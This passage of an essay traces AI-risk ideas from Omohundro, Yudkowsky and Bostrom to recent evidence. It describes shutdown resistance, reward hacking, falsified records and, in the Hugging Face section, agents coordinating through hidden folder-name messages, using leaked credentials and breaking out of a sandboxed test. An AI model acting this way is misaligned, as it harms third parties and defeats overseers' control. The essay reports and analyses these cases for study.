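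|---|---|
| Improve itself | a better program plays better chess |
| Act rationally | inconsistent choices waste resources that it could spend on chess |
| Keep its goal | a future version that preferred music would play less chess |
| Protect its measure of success | a false score would replace real chess |
| Protect itself | it cannot play if someone switches it off |
| Acquire resources and use them efficiently | money and computing power improve its game |

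The drives can also combine. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later account on Omohundro's website, describes a machine that protects itself by spreading copies over a wide area, so that losing one matters less. Omohundro also imagined the chess robot robbing people at cash machines to pay for its chess.

A small calculation shows why the off switch is such a problem. Suppose that the robot expects to win 10,000 more games if it stays on and none if its operator switches it off. If it resists and has a 1 per cent chance of success, it can expect to win

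0.01 × 10,000 = 100 games

which is better than none. It will therefore resist, although it has no fear of death.

The designers might try to fix this by rewarding the robot for being off. If the reward is worth less than 10,000 wins, the robot still gains by resisting. If it is worth more, the robot does better when it is off, and may misbehave to get switched off. Only a reward worth exactly 10,000 wins makes it indifferent, and the designers would have to change the reward whenever the robot's prospects changed.

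Omohundro thought this reasoning was simple. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he says that his nine-year-old nephew understood it and could explain it to friends. Omohundro had expected audiences to start discussing how to design safe systems, but at some of his early talks people stood up, red in the face, and shouted at him.

The critics had some grounds for doubt. By 2008 chess programs could beat the world champion, but none had tried to protect itself, because they evaluated only moves on the board. Skill at a task does not by itself produce the drives Omohundro described. The machine must also understand that it is a machine in a world with switches, money and people, and it must choose its actions by how far they advance a long-term goal. Omohundro's argument is strong for machines of that kind, but it does not show that every useful AI must work this way.

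The idea also appeared in fiction long before research papers. lukeprog points to *The Adolescence of P1*, a 1977 novel by Thomas Ryan about a program that spreads through computer networks. The program learns to protect itself and gather resources, then fakes its own death to grow in secret.

### Friendly AI

Yudkowsky's solution was to give the AI the right goals. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), an introduction published on Kurzweil's website, defines a Friendly AI as one whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to people and humanity. Yudkowsky distinguished this from Asimov's laws and other rules that restrain a machine from doing what it wants. He thought that "if the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," because a machine that could rewrite its own program would get around any such rule.

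Yudkowsky expected a Friendly AI to stay friendly for the same reason that Gandhi did not decide to become evil. Gandhi was free to change, but he cared about people and knew he would hurt them if he became evil. Here, Omohundro's drive to keep a goal works in people's favour. The same drive would make a mistake permanent, since a machine with a slightly wrong goal would resist changing it just as firmly. Yudkowsky therefore wanted an AI that would treat its programmers' description of good behaviour as evidence of what they meant, and correct the description where they had got it wrong.

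Friendly AI was also an answer to Vinge, who thought competition would favour machines without safety rules. Yudkowsky argued that if friendliness took less than a tenth of the work, a careful team could still finish first. But he made an exception for a world with so much computing power that researchers could produce an AI by trial and error, without understanding it. In that case he thought humanity might survive a race between ten leading projects, "but not a hundred". Developers in the 2020s relied on enormous computing power and often could not explain what their systems had learned, so his exception fits their position better than his main case does.

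In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky considers what a Friendly AI should aim at. He imagines a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would follow his instructions without helping him. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew the facts. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to work out everyone's volition by estimating what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be. The AI would then act only where these wishes agreed. Yudkowsky called the result humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition".

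Yudkowsky built several cautions into the plan. It should take much less agreement to stop something than to make it happen. If people's wishes turned out to be too confused to predict, the AI should shut down safely instead of guessing. A "Last Judge" might review the predicted outcome before the AI started and approve or reject it, but could not change it. Yudkowsky saw the plan as a first step, because the AI would then determine whether people wanted to replace the plan with something else.

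Yudkowsky himself raises the most serious objection, which is that perhaps only 20 per cent of people would turn out to care about fairness, and the other 80 per cent would vote to exclude them. He admits that this is "a real possibility", but refuses to rule it out by writing in a list of rights, because the programmers would then be taking over the world. He also concedes that the programmers are making a decision when they leave decisions to humanity, and another when they choose how to predict what people would want.

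Yudkowsky thought arguments of this sort distracted from the technical problem of how to give a machine any chosen goal and make the machine keep it. He announced that anyone who wanted to speculate on his email list about what the plan would produce must first donate to the institute, either $10 for 48 hours or $1,000 for a pass lasting until the singularity.

### The tanks and the smiling faces

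Yudkowsky used a story about the US Army to explain how a machine might learn the wrong goal. The story appears in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter he drafted in 2006 for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book that Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. Yudkowsky (2006) opens the chapter by warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people decide too early that they understand it.

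In the story, the Army wants a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to find camouflaged tanks. Researchers take 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They train the network on half of each set, and it classifies every picture in the other half correctly. The Pentagon then tries it on new photographs, and it does no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

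This probably never happened. Yudkowsky says in a footnote that the story may be apocryphal and that he could not find a first-hand report. The independent researcher Gwern Branwen later collected many versions, which differ on the country, the decade and what the network had learned, and he concluded that the story was probably a legend. In the early 1960s researchers did try to make machines find tanks in aerial photographs, and the story may have grown out of that work.

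Such mistakes do happen, however. In 2018 a team found that a network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays could also identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and that this could affect its diagnoses. Testing with held-out pictures doesn't reveal such a mistake when those pictures share the flaw of the training pictures. Yudkowsky feared that an AI might behave well throughout its development and go wrong only when its circumstances changed, for example by becoming powerful. Unlike the Army in the story, which tests the program and returns it, people might not be able to return a superintelligence.

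Yudkowsky applied the lesson to a proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. In 2001 Hibbard had suggested rewarding intelligent machines for making people happy. The machines would judge happiness from faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky asked whether a network trained on smiling faces would also count a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. If so, a superintelligence might fill the solar system with microscopic smiley faces, because they would earn it far more reward than a few billion happy people would.

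Hibbard objected in his *Reply to AIRisk* that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with one type of neural network. Reinforcement learning is a general framework that separates a machine's motives from its means of achieving them, as Yudkowsky did in his own discussions. Hibbard also thought it absurd that a superintelligent machine would fail to make a distinction that any person can. By then he had replaced his first proposal with a version in which the machine learns to recognise happiness from people's expressions of agreement.

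Hibbard was right about the terms, and a better recogniser would certainly reject a crude drawing. But Yudkowsky's worry applies even to an intelligent machine, which might know exactly what its designers meant and still pursue what they actually rewarded. A machine that searches for the highest score will tend to find the strange cases in which even a good recogniser is wrong. And if the recogniser were perfect, the machine could still score well by drugging everyone.

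### Bostrom's case for superintelligence soon

Bostrom put AI on a much longer list of dangers. His paper "Existential Risks" (2002), which Yudkowsky was already citing in 2001, defines an existential risk as one that could destroy intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. He lists eleven ways this could happen suddenly, roughly from most to least probable. Badly programmed superintelligence is fourth. Two of the three risks above it involve people using weapons on purpose: the misuse of nanotechnology and nuclear war. The third is that the world is a computer simulation and somebody turns it off.

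Bostrom did not think governments could stop technology altogether, so he recommended "differential technological development", which means trying to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up useful ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of others. Yudkowsky's policy of "selective support" was similar, but he had little faith in slowing anything down and thought it was nearly always better to choose a good technology and accelerate it.

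In 2003 Bostrom applied this principle to superintelligence and concluded that people should develop it, with great care, as soon as possible. He thought somebody would probably build it eventually, so humanity would have to take the risk anyway. A friendly superintelligence could remove other risks, including the use of nanotechnology in war or terrorism. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive its risks and then those of superintelligence.

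Suppose, to use invented figures, that there is a 20 per cent chance of nanotechnology destroying humanity and a 30 per cent chance of superintelligence doing so. The chance of survival is then:

- superintelligence first: 0.7 = 70 per cent
- nanotechnology first: 0.8 × 0.7 = 56 per cent

The order makes a large difference, but only if hurrying does not make superintelligence more dangerous. If haste raised its risk from 30 per cent to more than 44 per cent, developing it first would be the worse choice. The argument also depends on nanotechnology being close. It was not, so this reason for hurrying now looks much weaker than it did in 2003.

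In another paper of that year, "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom gave a reason for patience. If civilisation could last for a billion years, raising its chance of survival by one percentage point would add ten million years to its future on average, far more than any realistic delay would lose. By this reasoning, a faster route to superintelligence is worth taking only if it lowers the total risk. The longer lives and greater wealth that Kurzweil promised would hardly affect the decision.

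### Armies and governments

Yudkowsky and Bostrom wrote very little about how armies might use AI in ordinary wars. *Creating Friendly AI* mentions military power mainly as a reason to finish Friendly AI quickly, because Yudkowsky feared "planetary Armageddon due to military nanotechnology". He hoped that a Friendly AI working on nanotechnology would help build defences and refuse to build weapons. But he also imagined an AI telling a customer with an unethical request to buy a less intelligent AI that would obey, which an army could do.

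Yudkowsky thought governments would do more harm than good as regulators. Like Kurzweil, he thought a ban would only help the least responsible, such as a "rogue state" or a fringe group, while computers went on improving. He doubted that anyone could write an enforceable law that would guarantee a Friendly AI. He expected Congress to choose something like Asimov's laws because they sound reassuring. He preferred informal pressure from people who understood the subject, although he gave little reason to think a reckless company would listen to them.

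When people asked what would happen if al-Qaeda built an AI, Yudkowsky replied in 2004 that it would cover the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an. He was more worried about well-meaning university researchers with millions of dollars of venture capital, because they were far more likely to succeed first and their AI would kill everyone just the same. His reasoning holds if nobody can control a superintelligence, but who builds it matters a great deal if the builders can control it.

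One stated aim of Yudkowsky's 2004 plan was to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the AI's first instructions. If the machine served the wishes of all humanity, a country would lose less by letting another build it. This could prevent a race only if each government accepted an equal share of the influence and believed that its rival was telling the truth about the machine's goals. Yudkowsky admitted that he did not know whether even two careful projects could agree.

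In 2003 Bostrom warned that the creators of a superintelligence might make it serve only themselves. He also wrote, in "Existential Risks", that a powerful country or coalition might sometimes have to act alone and pre-emptively against an existential threat, even if that violated another country's sovereignty. De Garis's Terrans reason similarly, but Bostrom treated such action as a last resort and recommended trying to build international agreement first.

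Both men thought that a superintelligence might put an end to war by becoming the only power that mattered. Bostrom's term "singleton" covers a world government as well as a dominant machine. Yudkowsky imagined a "Sysop", a Friendly AI that would act as a kind of operating system for the solar system and let people do as they liked unless they tried to harm someone. He compared a world of many independent superintelligences to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. If each had a 1 per cent chance of being an aggressor, the chance that none out of a hundred would be one is

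0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 per cent

With only one superintelligence, the chance of avoiding an aggressor is 99 per cent. But if there were a hundred and one was bad, the other ninety-nine might be able to contain it, while nobody could contain a bad Sysop. Which arrangement is safer therefore depends on whether attack is easier than defence, and Yudkowsky admitted that this "could go either way".

Military robots and machine goals came up together briefly at the 2008 conference where Omohundro presented his paper. The roboticist Ron Arkin had just spoken about the ethics of military robots and joked that some listeners might wish he were talking about chess machines. According to Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), Omohundro replied that even chess robots could be harmful. He did not discuss what the drives he described would mean for an armed robot, which already has weapons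 and real enemies trying to destroy it. Carl Shulman, a researcher who worked with the Singularity Institute, discussed arms control in a 2009 paper.

### Doubts about an intelligence explosion

The critics mainly attacked the assumption that one machine could quickly become far more capable than everyone else. Yudkowsky defended it in his 2008 chapter by comparing AI to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. In a reactor, each splitting atom causes an average of *k* more atoms to split. The reaction dies out if *k* is below one and grows if it is above one. Fermi's reactor worked with a *k* of only 1.0006.

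Now suppose that each improvement an AI makes to itself leads to *k* further improvements. Below the threshold, one improvement produces a total of 1 ÷ (1 − *k*):

- *k* = 0.5: 2 improvements
- *k* = 0.9: 10 improvements
- *k* = 0.99: 100 improvements

When *k* reaches one, the total grows without limit. A small change in the program could therefore turn slow progress into an explosion with little warning. The comparison shows that a sudden jump is possible, but nobody had measured *k* for an AI, and *k* might fall as the easy improvements ran out.

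Robin Hanson challenged the idea in a blog debate with Yudkowsky in late 2008. He accepted that machines could make the economy grow much faster, but he expected the growth to be widely shared. Farming and industry had also changed the world through many small innovations that people copied and traded, so he saw no reason why one team should outgrow everyone else combined. Yudkowsky replied that humans had pulled far ahead of chimpanzees without trading any innovations with them, and that an AI able to redesign its own mind would resemble a new species more than a new company.

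Other critics doubted the remedy. In 2001 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel called *Creating Friendly AI* the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in years. He later warned in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* that proving an AI friendly might be impossible. A proof would probably require dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics, and somebody would first have to define friendliness precisely. Yudkowsky agreed that the mathematics was hard, but thought this made it more urgent to start.

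The most authoritative doubts came from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a panel of leading researchers to consider the long-term future of AI. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss gene-splicing. In its interim report, published that August, the panel expressed overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and a large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems, and suggested telling the public why scientists were generally comfortable about such outcomes.

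The panel's members knew the technology of 2009 far better than most singularity writers did, and its limits gave them good reason to doubt that superintelligence was near. But the short report contains almost no argument that an intelligence explosion could not happen later. Good's argument that even a small chance justified studying the safeguards still applied. The panel partly agreed, since it called for more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, and some members wanted a clearer definition of "intelligence explosion".

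The researchers were much less sceptical about weapons. John Markoff of the *New York Times* reported in July 2009 that they agreed robots able to kill autonomously already existed or soon would.

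## Does the danger come from the machine or from its users?

The AAAI panel doubted that machines would escape human control, but it expected people to build machines to kill. Singularity writers had already disagreed about whether to fear the machines or their users. Joy mainly feared people with powerful tools, and Kurzweil mostly agreed, except about strong AI. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Vinge were more afraid of the machine itself, which might do terrible harm even if everyone around it meant well.

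The answer affects what people should do. If Joy was right, governments should control who gets the tools. Ownership matters much less if Yudkowsky was right, because the machine will not do what its owner wants. The remedies can also conflict. A perfectly obedient machine would help a murderer, but one that refuses must sometimes overrule its user, so a great deal depends on its judgement.

### Three kinds of risk

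Most later writing on AI risk takes both fears seriously. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. More than a hundred experts contributed to it, and over thirty countries and international organisations nominated advisers.

Joy's fear falls under malicious use in the International AI Safety Report 2026, a category that includes biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. Yudkowsky's falls under malfunctions, as a loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. According to the report, published in February 2026, existing systems were not capable of this but were getting better at relevant skills, such as working without supervision.

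Systemic risks, such as job losses and a decline in people's ability to think for themselves, can arise without a malicious user or a disobedient machine. The closest early description is the passage by Kaczynski that alarmed Joy, in which people depend on machines too much to turn them off. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which doctors became about 6 per cent worse at finding tumours unaided after three months of working with AI. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. The machine Good imagined in 1970, which takes over by giving advice, would depend on this tendency to leave mistakes uncorrected.

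The dangers from the machine and from its users overlap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that people might deliberately cause a loss of control by releasing a highly autonomous AI. De Garis's Cosmists would release such an AI on purpose.

### People with powerful tools

Joy expected knowledge alone to put mass killing within reach of small groups. One test of this is whether AI can supply the practical knowledge that a beginner lacks. *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), by Götting and colleagues, contains 322 questions about problems that come up in a virology laboratory. Expert virologists with internet access got about 22 per cent right on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model got about 44 per cent right and outscored 94 per cent of the experts.

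Growing a dangerous virus also takes materials, equipment and manual skill, so a good score does not mean that a beginner with a chatbot could do it. Bengio and colleagues say it is still hard to tell how much these barriers hold people back. But several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an international group of experts who warned in London in April 2026 that AI is lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse. Joy's argument looks stronger than it did in 2000, but this evidence consists of test scores and warnings rather than actual attacks.

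People have already used AI for computer crime. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers told the model that it was working for a security firm and divided the job into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign. A few of the break-ins succeeded. The model also exaggerated its results and sometimes reported passwords that did not work.

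Anthropic sells the tool it was describing, and outside security researchers complained that it published too few technical details for them to check its account. If the account is right, it supports Joy's view that the user's purpose is what matters, since the model responded as though it were helping a defender. It fits less well with his worry about individuals and small groups, because this group apparently had a government behind it.

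Kurzweil had hoped that defenders would keep up with attackers. Bengio and colleagues describe a competition in which an AI agent found 77 per cent of the weaknesses in real software. This ability would be equally useful for repairing software and for attacking it, and they are uncertain which side will gain more.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must use a particular flaw to break into a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability, and had put each agent in a "sandbox", an environment meant to isolate it from the internet and other agents.

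The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two people from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They studied about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. The main events were:

1. On 8 July, agents with tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way noticed that they all fetched software from the same store. One of them began leaving messages there in the names of folders.
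2. Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and believed that a second program would check how they had got them. They started looking for ways to fool it.
3. On 10 July an agent found login details for Hugging Face that users had exposed on the internet, and shared them.
4. On 11 July agents uploaded a booby-trapped dataset and then ran their own programs on the company's servers. About 700 agents took part.
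5. On 13 July Hugging Face shut out the agents that were still running.

About 1,200 agents used the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

The agents were trying to fool a check that did not exist. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so the agents could have passed on the first day by submitting the flags they had calculated.

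OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions, but METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. METR's explanation fits better, since many agents already believed their tasks had no solution. However, its evidence is limited because the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents they described as often unreliable, they could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove confidential material from their report.

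### What the agents were after

The attack supports Yudkowsky's claim that a machine can do harm without malice. Fortune (2026) quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and suggested that the models might not have seen their actions as cheating. The transcripts contradict that suggestion, as METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined in because they thought it would help the other agents. The agents could tell what their designers meant and still pursued the score, which also answers Hibbard's objection to the smiley faces.

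Omohundro's list of drives predicted the agents' behavior less well. The agents did acquire resources, including passwords, internet access and somebody else's computing power. But he expected a machine to guard its measure of success against false scores, and these agents spent days trying to produce a false score. He also expected machines to protect themselves, yet some agents agreed to experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs so that others could learn from the result. One request was for a volunteer who would accept "permadeath". Many of the volunteers gave up little, because they had little time left or thought they had already failed, but Omohundro's chess robot does not behave this way.

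Good had imagined the American and Russian machines joining together, and this now looks surprisingly plausible because the OpenAI agents found each other and divided up the work. However, those agents were copies of a few similar models with similar tasks, and machines built by hostile governments would have less in common.

People also made the attack possible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the software store. OpenAI replaced it and restarted the tests three days later. It noticed the suspicious activity only on 19 July, six days after the attack ended.

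The impossible tasks played a large part. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore far more likely to come up there than one of the other 700:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47 times as likely

OpenAI also found that agents could be more than a hundred times less likely to attack its systems in this test when it gave them the instructions and software setup it uses for customers. It attributed the incident to a rare combination of events. That is hard to accept completely, because something similar had happened in May, when an agent working on an ordinary spreadsheet task could not open some files it needed and tried to break into the software store to reach the internet.

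The people at OpenAI were more like the well-meaning, well-funded researchers whom Yudkowsky thought more dangerous than al-Qaeda, and none of them was the malicious user Joy feared. But OpenAI also warns that criminals and other attackers will copy this method and use groups of agents on purpose. If they do, Joy's fear and Yudkowsky's will be hard to tell apart, because a criminal who starts such an attack may be unable to confine it to the chosen target.

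### How strong is the evidence for loss of control?

The Decoder reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, so the attack was not an isolated case. But none of this is loss of control as Bengio and colleagues use the term, because Hugging Face was able to lock the agents out.

Before the attack, most of the evidence came from laboratory experiments. In 2025 Palisade Research tested Good's worry about the off switch. It gave models mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. Some models rewrote the shutdown program so they could finish. OpenAI's o3 did this in 7 runs out of 100 even after Palisade had told it to allow the shutdown. Two researchers at Google DeepMind replied that the models had received conflicting instructions. When they told the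 models clearly that the shutdown took priority over the problems, the models they tested stopped resisting.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) show in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that it is easy to read too much into experiments like this. They examined 19 studies of eight properties that could lead to loss of control. For each study, three of the researchers separately judged whether it measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory.

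| Property | Verdict of Uuk and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Strategic deception | weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (cheating to score well) | weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning the wrong goal) | weakly plausible |
| Agency | weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | speculative, because two studies disagree |
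| Situational awareness | weakly implausible |

"Weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence, not the chance of disaster. The verdict is cautious even though the lead author works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI. The studies' most common weakness was their use of artificial situations. The Hugging Face attack partly fills this gap because, although it began in a test, the company and its servers were real. It is good evidence of reward hacking and weaker evidence of deception. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained commands with falsified records, but METR saw only small trials, and the deception was aimed at the automatic scorer, not people.

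Uuk and colleagues assessed systems released up to the middle of 2025, and even a careful review like theirs soon goes out of date. They also note that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties realistically, because a realistic test would itself be dangerous.

### Goals that nobody wrote

Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Omohundro usually described an AI whose designers choose a goal and build it in. Developers of modern AI systems don't write the goal into the program. They build a neural network with a vast number of adjustable connections, called weights. A training program shows the network examples, measures its mistakes and changes the weights to reduce them. Later in training, it rewards the network for completing tasks. The developers have to work out from the system's behaviour what it has learned to pursue.

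While investigating the attack, OpenAI found a clear example of an agent being rewarded for cheating. During training, OpenAI had asked the agent to recreate software that the agent could test but not read. The agent got access to the hidden original and copied it. Because the copy was perfect, the training program rewarded the agent, which made similar cheating more likely. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating increased during the training of the models behind the attack. The training was meant to teach them to solve problems, but it also taught them that they could be rewarded for breaking the rules.

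Some early writers came closer than others to describing AI that is trained. Moravec expected robots of the 2010s to learn from reward and punishment, and Good wanted to educate a machine much as people educate a child. Yudkowsky's story of the tanks and the weather is also about a trained network, although he hoped researchers would build a Friendly AI in a way they could understand.

The mistake matters because some early fears depended on it. An AI that takes every request literally is now hard to imagine, since language models are good at guessing what people mean. A chatbot that knew where Fred's diamond was would probably tell him that he had asked for the wrong box. But designers can check a written goal for errors, while developers who train a network have to rely on tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use.

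Trained systems also don't seem to have a single fixed goal. The same models behaved very differently when OpenAI gave them different instructions. This is partly good news, because Omohundro expected a machine to resist any change to its goal, whereas companies retrain their models all the time. But if behaviour depends this much on instructions, good behaviour in one setting is poor evidence of good behaviour in another.

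### From the Singularity Institute to Bletchley Park

The movement's ideas about machine goals outlasted its name. Around the end of 2012, the Singularity Institute sold its name and the Singularity Summit to Singularity University, and in January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) then presented these ideas in a form that academics and business leaders would read. It became a bestseller, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates recommended it.

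The people who built the leading AI companies already knew these arguments. Two founders of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, met their early investor Peter Thiel, who was also one of the institute's main donors, through the 2010 Singularity Summit. Sam Altman recommended Bostrom's book in a blog post in early 2015 and helped to found OpenAI that December. He later credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI and playing an important part in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky had wanted to warn people about a race to superintelligence, but he seems to have helped draw some of them into it. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, partly out of concern about safety.

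Governments followed in November 2023, when Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where Good had once worked. The attending countries commissioned the series of reports that Bengio chairs. The European Union's code of practice for AI companies lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that companies must assess.

Many early ideas now have technical names:

| Early idea | Who described it | Later term |
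|---|---|---|
| A machine arranges matters so that nobody will switch it off | Good, 1970 | shutdown resistance |
| An AI turns the solar system into computers to solve a problem | Yudkowsky, 2001 | instrumental convergence, power-seeking |
| A network learns to recognise the weather instead of tanks | Yudkowsky, 2006 | goal misgeneralisation |
| An AI makes tiny smiley faces because they earn reward | Yudkowsky, 2006 | reward hacking |
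| A program fakes its own death to grow in secret | Ryan, 1977 | strategic deception |
| Leaders hand decisions to a machine because their rivals will | Cade, 1966 | passive loss of control |
| Small groups gain the means of mass killing | Joy, 2000 | malicious use |

Later ideas that resemble the movement's did not always come from it. Machine-learning researchers found many cases of reward hacking because their programs kept doing it. The general fear is also much older than the movement. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) traces it to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) and to Alan Turing. In a passage from 1951 that lukeprog quotes, Turing said that people should at some stage "expect the machines to take control".

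### Does it matter where the ideas came from?

Some scholars think this history should make people suspicious. Geraci and Robinson compare the movement to Jewish and Christian apocalyptic beliefs and find that even the order of events matches. In some Christian traditions, Jesus rules on Earth for a thousand years before God creates a new world. In "Apocalyptic AI", machines first make the Earth a paradise and then replace biological life altogether.

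After visiting the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon, Moravec's university, Geraci also argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that promises of salvation helped robotics win prestige and research money, much of it from the military. This is a plausible account of why roboticists write popular books. It explains less about why the military funded their research, since DARPA's Strategic Computing programme was meant to produce practical military machines, not immortality.

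In the same collection of articles, Syed Mustafa Ali argues that Geraci did not go far enough because he left out race and colonialism. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's work on AI ethics, and the philosopher Émile Torres made a similar criticism of the whole field in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these movements share members, money and ideas, that they descend from twentieth-century eugenics, and that they inspired the race to build AGI. In their view, talk of saving or perfecting humanity lets companies avoid responsibility for the harm they do now, for example to badly paid workers and to people whom biased systems treat unfairly.

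There is evidence of historical links from eugenics through transhumanism to the AI companies. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was a president of Britain's Eugenics Society. I. J. Good saw selective breeding of people as the fallback if machines reached a limit. The connections between the Extropians' email list, the Singularity Institute and the AI companies are well documented.

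Gebru and Torres were already using the term TESCREAL in public by 2023, when James Hughes and Eli Sennesh objected that it treats people with very different politics as a single conspiracy. Kurzweil and Yudkowsky did disagree about nearly everything that mattered for safety. But people can share intellectual origins and still disagree, as Catholics and Protestants do, so the objection does not refute the history Gebru and Torres describe.

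A stronger reply is that an idea's origin does not determine whether it is true. Even if every early believer in machine takeover had been a eugenicist, 700 agents would still have joined the attack on Hugging Face. Several of the scientists who now warn about AI also came to the subject in another way. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton developed neural networks for decades and began to warn of catastrophe mainly after seeing what the language models of the early 2020s could do.

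A claim's origins matter when nobody can check it directly. Readers cannot test a forecast for 2045 and have to decide how far to trust the forecaster, so it is reasonable to ask what the forecaster hopes for and who funds the work. Origins can also explain why some dangers get more attention than others. A small group with money and a strong interest in extinction risk may well have drawn researchers away from more ordinary harms.

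Gebru and Torres argue that engineers cannot properly test a system meant to do everything, because nobody can list what it should and should not do. This is the most useful part of their case, and it does not depend on eugenics. They would rather companies built tools with a narrow, defined purpose. A company that did so would give up much of what makes general-purpose AI valuable. But when OpenAI set out to test one skill, breaking into practice software, its agents also organised themselves, falsified records and attacked another company. Yudkowsky would draw a different lesson about what to build, but he could hardly deny that the test failed.

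## Did military AI make war more precise and less deadly?

Kurzweil expected intelligent weapons to hit their targets more precisely and kill fewer people, and countries to fight one another less often. Twenty years later, many weapons are far more precise. But 2025 was one of the deadliest years since the Cold War, and small attack drones, which are among the most precise weapons ever made, have become a leading cause of civilian deaths in Ukraine. People still steer most of these drones, so recent wars are better evidence about his claim on precision than about his hopes for autonomous weapons.

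### What became of the forecasts

The table covers the movement's main military forecasts whose dates have passed, one forecast without a date, and two US military plans that Kurzweil reported in 2005.

| Forecast or plan | Made or reported | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many weapons are fully autonomous | 2002 | 2012 | missed: only a few kinds, mostly defensive |
| Swarms of tiny devices carry out attacks | 2005 | 2015 | missed |
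| A commander tells a swarm to "Take that hill" | 2005 | 2025 | missed, though small groups of drones can share out a strike |
| American forces are "largely robotic" | 2005 | 2025 | missed by a wide margin |
| The Army's Future Combat System enters service | 2005 | 2010s | cancelled in 2009 |
| Wars between states become rarer | 2005 | no date | wrong so far: a record number in 2025 |

The 2002 forecast failed even though such weapons were not too hard to build. Cooke (2019), in *Magic Bullets*, an article for a US Army magazine, says that a hobbyist could build a machine in a garage that finds and shoots people. Automated paintball guns had hit more than 70 per cent of moving targets, while a soldier needs to hit only 58 per cent of stationary ones to qualify as a marksman. Cooke, who ran the simulation centre at West Point, thought major armies held back because the machines could not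 tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. He wrote that a person still had to approve every shot.

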